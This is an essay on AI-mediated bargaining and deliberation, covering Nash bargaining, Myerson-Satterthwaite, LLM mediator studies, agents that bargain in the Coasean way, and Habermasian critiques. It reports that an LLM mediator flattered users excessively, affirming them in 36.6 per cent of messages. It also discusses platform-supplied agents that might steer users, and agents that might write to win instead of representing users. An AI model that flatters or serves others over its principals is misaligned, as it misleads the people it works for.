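Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms, which drops the condition about unavailable deals, also leaves exactly one solution. Under that solution, each person should get the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. The small playground comes closest to that here, with 70 per cent of the maximum for the family and 80 per cent for the nurse, but in other cases the solution differs from Nash's.

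*Rational Bargaining* (2026) raises a more theoretical complaint about both rules. If two people want the same indivisible object, Nash's rule has the arbitrator toss a coin. A decision maker with consistent preferences, in economists' usual sense, would toss a coin only if she did not mind who won, and then she could just as well hand the object to either person. Nash's rule requires the toss, so a mediator that follows it cannot be pursuing one consistent goal. Most people would probably prefer the coin toss, though, so the argument may count against this notion of consistency as much as against Nash's rule.

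### Fallbacks and lies

Now suppose the landlord promises the nurse a somewhat better flat if the talks collapse. Her disagreement point rises from 0 to 2. The plans are worth the same as before, but her gains from them fall to 0, 2 and 3, and the products become 0, 14 and 15. The garden, her favourite plan, now wins because she would lose less if the talks failed.

The same arithmetic works against the nurse if the family has somewhere else to go. With a fallback of 5 for the family and 0 for the nurse, the products are 10 for the large playground, 8 for the small one and 0 for the garden, so the nurse ends up with the plan she likes least. A "fair bargain" under Nash's rule may not protect the weaker party, because the result depends on each side's power to walk away. An association could measure everyone's gains from a more equal starting point, but that would be a political decision about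 who deserves what, and the residents may want to make it themselves. The resulting deal would also be harder to enforce, since a family with a good alternative can leave.

The nurse can also do better without a generous landlord, by keeping her fallback at 0 and telling the mediator that the small playground is worth 3 to her when it is really worth 4. The products become 20, 21 and 25, so the garden wins and she gets 5 instead of the 4 she would have got by being honest. Private interviews remove her fear that the family will exploit what she says, but she still has a reason to mislead the mediator.

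These results depend on the residents choosing one plan for certain. Nash also allowed the two sides to settle on a lottery, which few residents' associations would use but which would soften both results. With the better fallback, the nurse would then have a three-in-four chance of the garden and a one-in-four chance of the small playground. If she lied as before, she would have a two-in-three chance of the garden and a one-in-three chance of the large playground. That is worth 4 to her on average, the same as if she told the truth. She would still gain a little if she told a smaller lie and rated the small playground at 3.85.

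### What no mediator can do

Economists have worked for decades on procedures that would reward honesty, and their main result is discouraging. Suppose a resident owns a garage that a commuter wants for bicycles. Each values it at somewhere between €0 and €1,000, with every figure equally likely, and knows only their own figure.

A mediator can get honest answers if a third party subsidises the sale. The owner and the commuter each report their figure in private, and the sale goes ahead if the commuter's is higher. The commuter pays the owner's figure, and the owner receives the commuter's. Neither can improve their own price by lying, because it depends on the other's report. But if the owner reports €300 and the commuter €700, the commuter pays €300, the owner receives €700, and the third party has to supply the remaining €400. The subsidy averages about €167 across all possible pairs of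 figures, including those that lead to no sale.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure gets round this. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. Each side's value is private and independent of the other's, the two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value in each range is possible. No procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

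- Each side does best by being honest, as long as the other side is honest.
- Neither side, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- No outsider puts in money.

They also worked out the smallest subsidy that would make the other three conditions possible. It is the integral of F₁(t) × (1 − F₂(t)) over the values that both might hold, where F₁(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t and F₂(t) is the same probability for the buyer. For the garage this comes to one sixth of €1,000, the same €167.

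The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including haggling, sealed bids and a month of interviews with an AI, because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any procedure, a broker could ask both people for their true values in confidence, then play each person's best strategy for them and reach the same outcome. Neither person could gain by lying, because a lie would only lead the broker to play a different strategy, and the original one was already their best. A simple procedure with honest reports can therefore achieve anything a complicated one can. Since no simple procedure of this kind meets the four conditions, no other procedure does. Better reasoning doesn't help a more capable AI here, because the obstacle is what people have an incentive to disclose.

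The best possible procedure for the garage completes a sale only if the commuter values it at least €250 more than the owner does. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a simple game does equally well. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. Both sides hold out for a better price, so an owner who values the garage at €400 asks for about €517, a commuter who values it at €600 offers about €483, and a deal worth €200 falls through. In all, 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that a suitable fixed price loses no more than half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

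The theorem's result also depends on its conditions. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more, a fixed price between the seller's and the buyer's possible values always leads to an efficient trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* points out that Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that a euro is worth the same to people whatever else they get, and that without this assumption efficient trade is sometimes possible. Research since the theorem has also found that two people who each own half of an object can sometimes divide it efficiently, which is encouraging for a courtyard that the residents own together. The efficiency loss shrinks towards zero when there are many buyers and sellers of ordinary goods, but it gets worse as the group grows when people are paying for a public good, such as the courtyard lamp. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026)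 still treats private information as a basic obstacle in negotiations over several things at once.

The theorem also wouldn't apply to an AI that could find out people's values without asking them, because the values would no longer be private. Such an AI might read the nurse's messages or study what she has paid for silence in the past, but few people would welcome it as a mediator. It is also unclear how well current models can work out what someone is hiding. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents that bargained over prices with a simulated opponent whose limits and urgency the researchers knew. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals, but they differed in how accurately they judged the opponent's hidden position. These agents bargained for one side, so the result is only indirect evidence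 about mediators.

### How a language model finds out what people want

Most people are not trying to mislead anyone, but they cannot say offhand that a small playground is worth 7 to them. In Nash's theory, if the large playground counts as 10 and no deal as 0, a value of 7 means the family would be equally happy with the small playground for certain or with a 70 per cent chance of the large one and a 30 per cent chance of no deal.

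A mediator can find this number by asking the family to choose between two options at a time. It first asks whether they would prefer the small playground or a 50 per cent chance of the large one. If they choose the small playground, it raises the chance to 90 per cent, and if they then prefer the gamble, it tries a chance in between. Many people find gambles confusing, so a program can also ask them to choose between two plans without any gamble and estimate scores from the answers, as the ranking model in the Habermas Machine does.

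Ten yes-or-no decisions about a courtyard make 1,024 possible plans, and nobody will compare them all. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that asks a few questions, searches for a plan that would suit both sides, and uses what it finds to choose the next questions. The mediator never needs anyone's complete preferences in advance. If a language model adds ordinary conversation to this process, a resident might mention an option that nobody had listed.

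Bergen and Kraus tested the conversation part. Their system uses four programs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to prepare one person for a negotiation. One estimates what the person wants and how they feel. Another talks with the person, first building rapport and then moving to preferences, trade-offs and the other side's point of view. A critic checks each message before the person sees it, and the last program writes a report for a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus separated the estimating from the talking because a single prompt that has to do everything tends to do some of it badly.

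In the first study, 38 students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by a similar amount in both groups. Students became significantly more confident in their own negotiating only after talking to a professional, and felt significantly better prepared to stick to their principles only after talking to the AI. Neither group felt better prepared to understand their roommates.

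The AI inferred what the students wanted more accurately than the professionals did. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight than small ones, was 0.61, 36 per cent lower than the professionals' 0.95. This is the paper's most promising result for anyone who hopes an AI could supply the inputs to a fair bargain. But it comes from one invented dispute, and the professionals had to make their estimates while holding a conversation.

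The AI also agreed with people too much. Affirming content appeared in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent of the professionals'. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked to the professionals rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus suspect that the validation made people hold more firmly to their positions. That would be a serious fault in a mediator, since a bargain depends on people finding out what they can give up.

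The second study used rewritten instructions. The AI now had to challenge vague answers, ask what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently, and make people consider a backup plan. The critic became stricter and rejected 22.2 per cent of messages, up from 2.6 per cent. With 22 new students, the affirmation rate fell to 16.8 per cent. Confidence in negotiating still rose significantly, but the rise in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was no longer statistically significant. People may like a flattering mediator better, but the study was too small to settle this, and no experiment randomly assigned students to the old or new version.

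None of these students went on to negotiate. They reported how prepared they felt a few minutes after a pleasant conversation, and people who feel well prepared can still do badly. The system also had input from only one roommate, so it couldn't spot a trade that depended on what the others wanted. Bergen and Kraus plan to run it for all the parties at once, with a human mediator reading the reports. They don't propose replacing the mediator.

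In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested what happens when the mediator already knows both sides' preferences. In their experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and an AI played the angry buyer. They argued about a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered, and the mediator could see both sides' points. Some disputes had an AI mediator using versions of GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator recruited online, and some had no mediator.

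The AI used the information much more than the human mediators did, suggesting a trade-off at 38 per cent of the moments when it could have spoken, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. The humans tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI proposed specific packages, such as a return for a full refund with the buyer paying the postage. When the two sides' priorities differed enough for trades to be worthwhile, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total than the human mediators did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Talks collapsed in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

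There is fair evidence that an AI proposes more trades than a novice, but only weak evidence that people end up with better deals. Trained mediators might have used the points far better. The sellers' priorities also shifted during the argument, and the rankings they gave before and after correlated at only 0.58. A mediator that calculates a bargain from what people said at the start could therefore be using slightly outdated priorities. Companies have begun to sell this kind of help, including a product called Mediator.ai, whose claims are untested.

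### Values that have no price

The retired teacher, who holds the lime tree sacred, could object to the whole exercise because the tree has no price, which is also a problem for the mathematics. Nash's theory assumes that a person can compare any two prospects, and that when someone ranks three results, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For the teacher, the best result is a restored courtyard with the tree, the middle one is the cracked courtyard with the tree, and the worst is a felled tree. If he would refuse any chance of losing the tree, even one in a million or smaller, no such gamble exists. Any finite penalty for the felled tree becomes negligible when the chance is small enough, so utility numbers could explain his refusals only if the cracked courtyard were worth as much to him as the restored one. He prefers the restored one, so no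 utility numbers describe him.

In an MIT thesis, *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, Chen (2025) found that AI negotiators in simulated negotiations did very well at trading ordinary interests but struggled with beliefs and values. They tended to oversimplify the moral reasoning or obscure its cultural background.

One reply is that the mediator can strike out every plan that involves felling the tree and bargain over the rest. The teacher then never has to name a price, which also avoids the backlash against material rewards that Ginges and colleagues found. Nash's rule still works on the shorter list of plans. But if two residents hold sacred values that together rule out every plan, neither this method nor any other formula can produce a bargain.

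A shorter list also gives people a new way to lie. If the nurse says that sleep is sacred to her and that no playground is acceptable, only the garden remains, and she does as well as she did by misreporting her points. A veto is valuable and easy to claim, so the mediator would need some way to tell the teacher's conviction from the nurse's tactic. A long interview might help, because a person who has thought about a tree for thirty years can usually say more than someone who made up a principle last week. But a good liar, or a nurse who had a language model write her answers, could probably pass that test.

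Defenders of the numbers can also point out that people take small risks with things they call priceless. The teacher may let children climb the tree, or accept a bicycle shed whose foundations come near its roots. If so, he risks a small chance of harm for an ordinary benefit, and a patient questioner could work out a price from his choices. This is a good reason not to take every claim of sacredness at face value. It is a much weaker reason to use the price, because tolerating a risk to the tree is different from agreeing to sell it, and he may well be insulted when the mediator produces a figure.

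A more hopeful reply is that an AI could suggest symbolic concessions, like those that reduced opposition in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues. The family might offer to put the teacher's name on a plaque by the tree, although that would be almost no sacrifice and may count for less than giving up something dear to them. The gesture also may not work once people know that a program thought of it. Chen recommends that a person check the AI's handling of values before anyone relies on it, and that seems right for the lime tree. The hours of the ball games and the price of the windows are much better suited to calculation.

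## The case for personal agents that bargain for their owners

The people in the building next door sleep above the courtyard wall, and no mediator has yet asked them about the ball games. Somebody would have to find out who minds the noise, talk to each of them, agree on a sum and make sure the family kept to the agreed hours. That is too much trouble for an afternoon's football. If everyone had a personal agent, though, the agents might settle the matter for them in seconds. Supporters of this idea take their economics from Ronald Coase.

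### Coase's argument

Economists before Coase usually treated a nuisance as something one party does to another, so they proposed making the culprit pay damages, taxing him or moving him elsewhere. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that protecting one party harms the other, as stopping the ball games protects the nurse but harms the children. Somebody has to decide which harm to avoid, and Coase argued that the two sides would reach the most valuable outcome themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

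His example is a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the third steer would earn its owner $2, he keeps only two, whatever the law. If he has to pay for damage, the third steer would lose him money. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to do without it, and he accepts because that is more than it would earn. If the third steer would earn $4, he keeps it under both laws, because that is more than the $3 he would owe in damages, which is also the most the farmer would pay to be rid of it. So the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

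Bargaining can also produce solutions that a rule about damages would not. Coase imagines a piece of land on which the farmer makes $2 a year in profit while the cattle do $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays the $3 and the farmer keeps his $2 profit. Both would do better if the cattle-raiser paid the farmer $2.50 to leave the land unplanted.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. When these transaction costs exceed what the parties would gain from a deal, they don't make one, and then who starts with the legal right does affect the outcome. For factory smoke, which may affect a vast number of people, Coase discusses direct government regulation as an alternative.

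### Krier's proposal

Séb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes on this subject in a personal capacity. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) argues that governments regulate so much because private bargaining has been too difficult, and that AI agents could make it easy. Each person's agent would learn over many conversations what its owner will put up with and pay for. It might know that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or that she would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her journey. It could then make many deals that are too small for a person to bother with.

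In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent sets a high price on diesel fumes, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay the street's "clean air fee" or take another road. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the way, because their owners want her to get there. A flat ban on traffic would treat the two journeys alike. A third party could hold the money in escrow until both sides have done what they promised.

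In another example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. The developer's agent has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree. The building goes up, and the owners are compensated, only if that price is less than the site is worth to the developer. A single owner could hold out for an absurd sum, so Krier suggests that the owners pool their claims. Each privately enters the lowest amount they would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He claims that honesty is then the best strategy.

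Krier would have agents bargain over commercial matters, such as delivery routes, according to what their principals are willing to pay. Each person would have an equal vote on a community's basic values, regardless of wealth. The essay leaves the border between the two unclear. It lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, but in its example the developer can buy the owners' consent to change it. The other residents can keep offering the retired teacher money if the lime tree is a commercial matter, but eleven households can outvote him if it is a community value.

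The state would do less than it does now, but it would still define property rights, enforce contracts, punish crime and protect constitutional rights. If the delivery company agreed to the fee and then refused to pay, a court would have to enforce the agreement. The law would also limit what an agent may do for its user. Within those limits, the company that supplies the agent would set its terms of service, and the user would direct the agent within those terms. Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal because dissatisfied users can switch to another provider.

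### What cheap bargaining does to a market

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded about this prospect in *The Coasean Singularity*, but they agree that agents could search, negotiate and monitor contracts at very low cost. An agent's time is nearly free, so a renter's agent can bargain with many landlords at once and start more than a year before the lease begins. Agents can also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant, for example, may worry about what an employer will conclude if she asks about maternity leave. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, asking about leave no longer reveals anything about the applicant.

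Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make some well-known matching procedures practical. These procedures require each person to rank all the options, and nobody will rank thousands of jobs by hand. An agent could infer the ranking from a conversation and the person's past choices. How well this works will probably depend on the decision. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, light and the journey to work, among other things, so the buyer's agent has many more preferences it could get wrong.

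Even so, Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. Each job-seeker gains by sending hundreds of tailored applications, but employers then have to sort through them all. A reader commenting on Krier's Cosmos Institute essay added that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows that a person cares. A neighbour who goes to a residents' meeting to complain about noise shows that it matters to her, while a complaint filed automatically by her agent shows very little. Platforms might respond by charging for each message, which would bring back some of the costs that agents had removed.

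Another worry is who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform provides the way a bowling alley provides shoes. The platform's agent may work better on that platform because it has access to more data, but it may also steer users towards whatever the platform wants to sell. If platforms block outside agents, unhappy users cannot easily switch, which weakens the competition Krier relies on. One of the five economists who wrote the chapter works for Amazon, although the chapter gives only their own views.

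In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild points out that researchers often compare agents with an ideal representative who knows everything, when the fairer comparison is with real people, who are often vague about what they want. But he also notes that a misunderstanding matters much more when an agent can complete a transaction than when it only brings back options. That concern applies to Krier's agents, which would have to complete transactions constantly.

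### Does honesty pay?

We can test Krier's claim about the pooled offer with numbers. Suppose ten owners each need at least €7,000 to accept the building, and the developer would pay up to €100,000. The owners need €70,000 in total, so a deal would leave €30,000 to share.

First suppose that each owner receives what they ask for. If one asks for 11 and the other nine ask for 7, the total is 74, so the deal goes ahead and the owner who exaggerated gains 4. Every owner can reason the same way, but if all ten ask for 11, the total is 110 and the deal fails. They would do well if they all asked for exactly 10, because asking for more would make the deal fail and asking for less would give up money. But 10 is still an exaggeration, and owners who don't know the developer's limit or one another's figures could easily ask for too much in total.

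Krier answers that every owner would receive a common clearing price rather than their own figure, so padding a figure would not increase that owner's payment. Whether this is true depends on how the software sets the price, which the essay doesn't specify.

If the software sets the common price from the owners' figures, the price must be at least as high as the highest figure, because every owner has to accept it. When all ten owners honestly enter 7, each gets 7. If one enters 10 instead, each gets 10, the total is exactly 100, and the deal still goes through. The owner who lied gains 3. When owners have different needs, most can't change the price with a small exaggeration, but the one with the highest figure can.

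Owners do have reason to be honest if their figures can't affect the price. Suppose the developer offers each owner 10 before seeing any figures, and the software only checks whether every owner's minimum is 10 or less. An owner who exaggerates can lose the deal but can't raise the payment. This works for ten owners who each need 7. But suppose nine owners need 5 and the tenth, who has lived there for forty years, needs 15. Together they need only 60 of the 100 on offer, yet the deal fails because 10 is too little for her. Raising everyone's payment to 15 would cost 150. The software could save the deal by paying her more than the others, but then every owner would have a reason to claim a similar attachment to their home.

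Economists have a payment rule that makes honesty each owner's best choice, whatever the owners need. It pays each owner the most they could have asked for without making the deal fail. In the original example, the developer will pay at most 100 and the other nine owners ask for a total of 63, so each owner gets 37 and the ten together get 370. Someone else would have to pay the remaining 270. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem describes the same kind of shortfall for one buyer and one seller.

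Krier also proposes penalties. Owners who keep naming extreme figures might have to pay a regular tax on the amount they claim. At 10 per cent a year, claiming 11 instead of 7 would cost an owner an extra 0.4. If there is an even chance of a deal that year and owners receive what they ask for, the lie is worth 2 on average, so the tax would have to reach 50 per cent to deter it. The owner who truthfully needs 15 would pay the tax too. Krier would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate other people for their losses. That should discourage hold-outs, but owners would no longer be free to refuse.

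### From ten owners to a thousand

The problem gets worse as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows what a yes would be worth to them, and these values are independent. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under very mild conditions, the probability of a worthwhile yes approaches zero as the number of people increases. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

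For example, suppose a thousand owners each need either 2 or 12, with equal probability, and the developer would pay 10 per owner. The owners need 7 on average, so the deal is almost certainly worth making. But with so many owners, one owner's answer has almost no effect on whether it goes ahead. An owner who needs 2 can therefore claim to need 12 with little risk, and will do so if the claim brings in noticeably more money. The only way to prevent this is to pay both kinds of owner nearly the same. Those who need 12 will veto anything less, so everyone must get about 12. That comes to about 12,000, but the developer will pay only 10,000.

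Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the result to people who know a good deal about their neighbours but little about strangers. They conclude that in a large group the bargain either changes almost nothing or forces a change on some people against their will. They also cite an example from the American oil industry. When many people own land above one oil field, running the field as a single unit is generally more efficient, and the owners broadly agreed on this. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully unified.

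This problem comes from people's incentives, so faster communication would not solve it. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond to name a price for a factory's pollution. The agents might well find one another that quickly, but each resident would still gain by exaggerating the harm. A loyal agent would probably be better than its owner at working out how far to exaggerate.

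Supporters could reply that Lehrer and Neeman assume an anonymous procedure, in which the outcome depends on how many people report each value and not on who they are. Other economists have designed procedures that get honest answers by using what each person believes about the others. Lehrer and Neeman think these would be too complicated to run in a large group, although computers might be able to handle the complexity. But the software would also need to know in advance how each resident's beliefs about the others relate to what that resident wants. This would require a lot of information about a thousand people, few of whom would want to be asked for it.

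Residents could also let a majority accept the developer's offer for everyone. Then a single hold-out couldn't stop the building, but the owner who has been there for forty years might have to accept 10 when she needs 15.

### Wealth, starting rights and harms without a price

One objection to constant bargaining is that rich people would usually win. Krier replies that good agents will become cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's. Until then, governments could pay for basic agents, as they pay for public defenders, or give people vouchers for computing power. Poor residents could also bargain together, and communities could make their most important decisions by equal vote, so that wealth would give no advantage.

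These measures would narrow the gap between one person's agent and another's, but two equally good agents can still have very different budgets. The phone comparison may also be wrong. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, and the wealthy would then have the best representation in the biggest disputes. Another reader at the Cosmos Institute worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system. If votes are equal, one person might get extra votes by running fifty agents under fifty names. Preventing that requires proof that each agent belongs to a different person, and proposals for this include scanning people's irises.

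The law also has to establish who holds which right before bargaining begins. Either the nurse has a right to quiet that the family must buy, or the family has a right to make noise that the nurse must pay them to give up. Coase's cattle example suggests that the courtyard will end up the same either way, but that can fail when people are short of money. Suppose the playground is worth €900 to the family. The nurse would want €1,000 to give up a right to quiet, but could afford only €300 to buy one. There will then be a playground only if the family starts with the right to make noise.

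Krier accepts this point and calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that existing law provides and change them through democratic politics. That is reasonable, but it leaves much of the dispute to political institutions that he calls slow, captured and dysfunctional. He hopes agents will improve those institutions too, by telling governments in more detail what citizens want.

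Some harms have no sensible price. Krier concedes that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen, and says the state must forbid such dangers outright. Smaller harms can raise a similar problem. A parent who needs money might accept a fee to let a truck through, and their child with asthma would breathe the fumes. The state could forbid that deal too, but each such ban is another regulation, and Krier wanted to reduce the need for regulation.

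### Promises that hold

Even when agents have found a good deal, people may not keep to it, as in the weeding game. Game theorists have studied a device that can change this. They also call it a mediator, though it is much simpler than the mediators described so far. It makes the decision for anyone who chooses to delegate it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance.

The rule for the weeding is to send both neighbours to work if both have delegated, and to keep a neighbour at home if only that one has. Each neighbour now has three options. The payoffs are the same as before, with A's listed first.

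| | B delegates | B helps | B stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A helps** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A stays home** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating, 1 by staying home and 0 by helping. A therefore does best by delegating too, and so does B if A delegates. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because neither neighbour can gain by changing their choice alone. Delegating also never gives A less than staying home would, since the device won't send A out to weed alone.

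Both neighbours staying home is also an equilibrium, because a neighbour who delegates alone still gets only 1. The device makes cooperation possible, but somebody may still have to persuade the neighbours to try it.

It also needs a binding commitment. If A can still pull out once B is committed, A will stay home and get 5 instead of 3, and B, foreseeing this, won't delegate. The device must therefore either control what the neighbours do or impose a penalty for breaking the promise that is larger than the 2 points gained. For example, each neighbour could leave a deposit worth 3 points and lose it by not turning up, though someone would have to check who came. When a deal involves only money, software can hold the payment and release it automatically. Deals about weeding, noise or building work need sensors, inspectors or, in the end, a court to enforce them.

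This limits how ratification can work. The neighbours can study the rule as long as they like before they delegate, but they can't keep a right to reject the result, because then the promise would not bind them. A resident who wants her agent to make thousands of binding deals must therefore approve most of them in advance, in general terms.

With twelve households, the rule is harder to choose. If the device sends people to weed only when all twelve have delegated, one refusal cancels the work. If eleven are enough, each household would like to be the one that doesn't delegate.

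### Agents that deliberate for people

The public platform HABERMOLT, where people's agents deliberate for them, has tried something closer to Krier's equal votes. It involves no payments, and its results are not binding. By May 2026, Low and colleagues had counted 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

The platform uses the same Schulze method as the Habermas Machine but leaves the drafting to the agents. An agent can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. There are no rounds, so participants never need to be online together. When a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. Each agent can move the statement the next time it runs, but until then the result depends partly on a placement that no agent or person chose.

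Since the agents both write the statements and vote on them, they might write to win instead of representing their users. Low and colleagues therefore compared the platform's method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two language models from other companies judged whether each method's statement represented each agent's profile and opinion better than a statement that a model had written in a single step. The platform's statements won 62 per cent of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93 per cent from the other, the best result of any method with both judges.

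The platform's statements were also vague. On a five-point scale for how easily a policymaker could act on them, they scored 2.2 and 1.5, while statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. A statement that names who must do what by when will lose some supporters, so there may be a real trade-off between specificity and support. The representation scores deserve some caution. The two judges gave statements from the model told to be specific win rates of 26 and 87 per cent, and none of the scores came from asking the users whether a statement represented them.

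It is also doubtful that the agents represent their users well, because the opinions they write from memory tend to be alike. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 such opinions in one deliberation began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar. Krier expects agents to represent people better as they learn more about them, but on HABERMOLT the agents with longer user profiles wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the rest.

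Few users correct their agents. Of 91 people whose HABERMOLT-run agents had submitted an opinion, eight had ever revised one. Low and colleagues also looked at 12 exchanges in which users told the agent what was wrong. Some users wanted to soften claims, such as one that called AI "essential" infrastructure when the user preferred "supporting". The platform's instructions may have contributed, because they tell agents to state a clear position and avoid hedging words such as "however". Another user complained of not understanding what the agent had written.

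A correction can update the agent's memory and so change what it writes in future, but it does not change opinions the agent has already submitted in other deliberations. The user has to find and fix those one at a time, and there are more of them if the agent has been busier. HABERMOLT at least allows users to do this, whereas if a bargaining agent had misunderstood the nurse and sold her quiet mornings under a binding contract, she would have to buy them back.

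## The case that people must reach agreement themselves

Suppose instead that the software accurately interprets what the nurse and the other eleven households have written and drafts a courtyard plan that all twelve approve. Several political theorists would still deny that the residents had made a decision together.

If a pollster found that all twelve households happened to favour ball games from three until seven, the finding would bind nobody, because it would only record what each household separately preferred. To make it a decision, the residents would have to adopt the plan and, on this view, justify it to one another. The family would hear why the nurse can live with seven o'clock but not eight, and she would hear what the children are giving up. If a ball then hit her window at half past seven in June, she could hold the family to what they had told her. If everyone had only approved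 a paragraph on a screen, she could point to the paragraph, but not to a promise the family had made to her.

### What Habermas asked of a discussion

This view owes most to Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named its machine. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, his test for a valid norm is that everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a rational discussion. Participation matters here because a program might predict what people would agree to without any discussion. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* adds that the people a decision affects are the ones entitled to present their interests.

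Habermas's rules for such a discussion have three levels, and *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* sets out the first two. On the logical level, speakers must not contradict themselves or use the same expression in different senses. On the dialectical level, they may assert only what they believe, and they need a reason to dispute something that is not under discussion. On the rhetorical level, anyone capable of taking part may join in, question any claim, introduce new ones and voice their own needs, and nobody may use pressure to stop them. Real meetings fall short of these rules, so the rules are mainly useful as a standard for judging them.

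Habermas also distinguishes people who are open to agreement from those who only want to impose a position, whom he describes as acting strategically. The nurse would be acting strategically if she called her sleep sacred just to win the garden.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine mistook this openness to agreement for a duty to reach it. In a 2022 article Habermas called consensus "unattainable", and he valued political dispute because it can improve what people believe. A discussion can therefore meet his conditions and end in disagreement. People must also be able to reopen any result later (fallibility) and to challenge any topic or rule, including the rules of the discussion itself (reflexivity).

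### The same steps with a machine

Set beside a discussion on Habermas's terms, the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine looked like this.

| Step | Discussion on Habermas's terms | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Participants can raise any topic and challenge the procedure | A language model wrote questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed some |
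| Stating a view | People speak to one another | Each person writes to the machine |
| Challenging a view | Anyone can ask anyone for a reason and reply to it | Participants cannot question one another |
| Finding common ground | People change their proposals when they hear a good reason | The machine drafts texts and predicts how people will rank them |
| Objecting to a draft | The others hear the objection and answer it | The machine receives the objection and writes new drafts |
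| Ending | People may agree or not, and can reopen the matter | People rank the drafts, and one wins |

The largest loss is probably in the third step. Say the nurse writes that she can't have noise before three. At a meeting, the father could ask whether that includes her days off, and she would have to answer him. If she said no, the children might gain two free mornings a week. But when they both write only to the machine, he doesn't know there is anything to ask.

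The round of criticism comes closest to an exchange of reasons, but no neighbour has to accept an objection or say why it fails. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their later paper, which leaves live discussion to human moderators or other software. The comparison is therefore an argument against using the machine alone, as the experiments did, but a much weaker argument against using it to prepare for a meeting.

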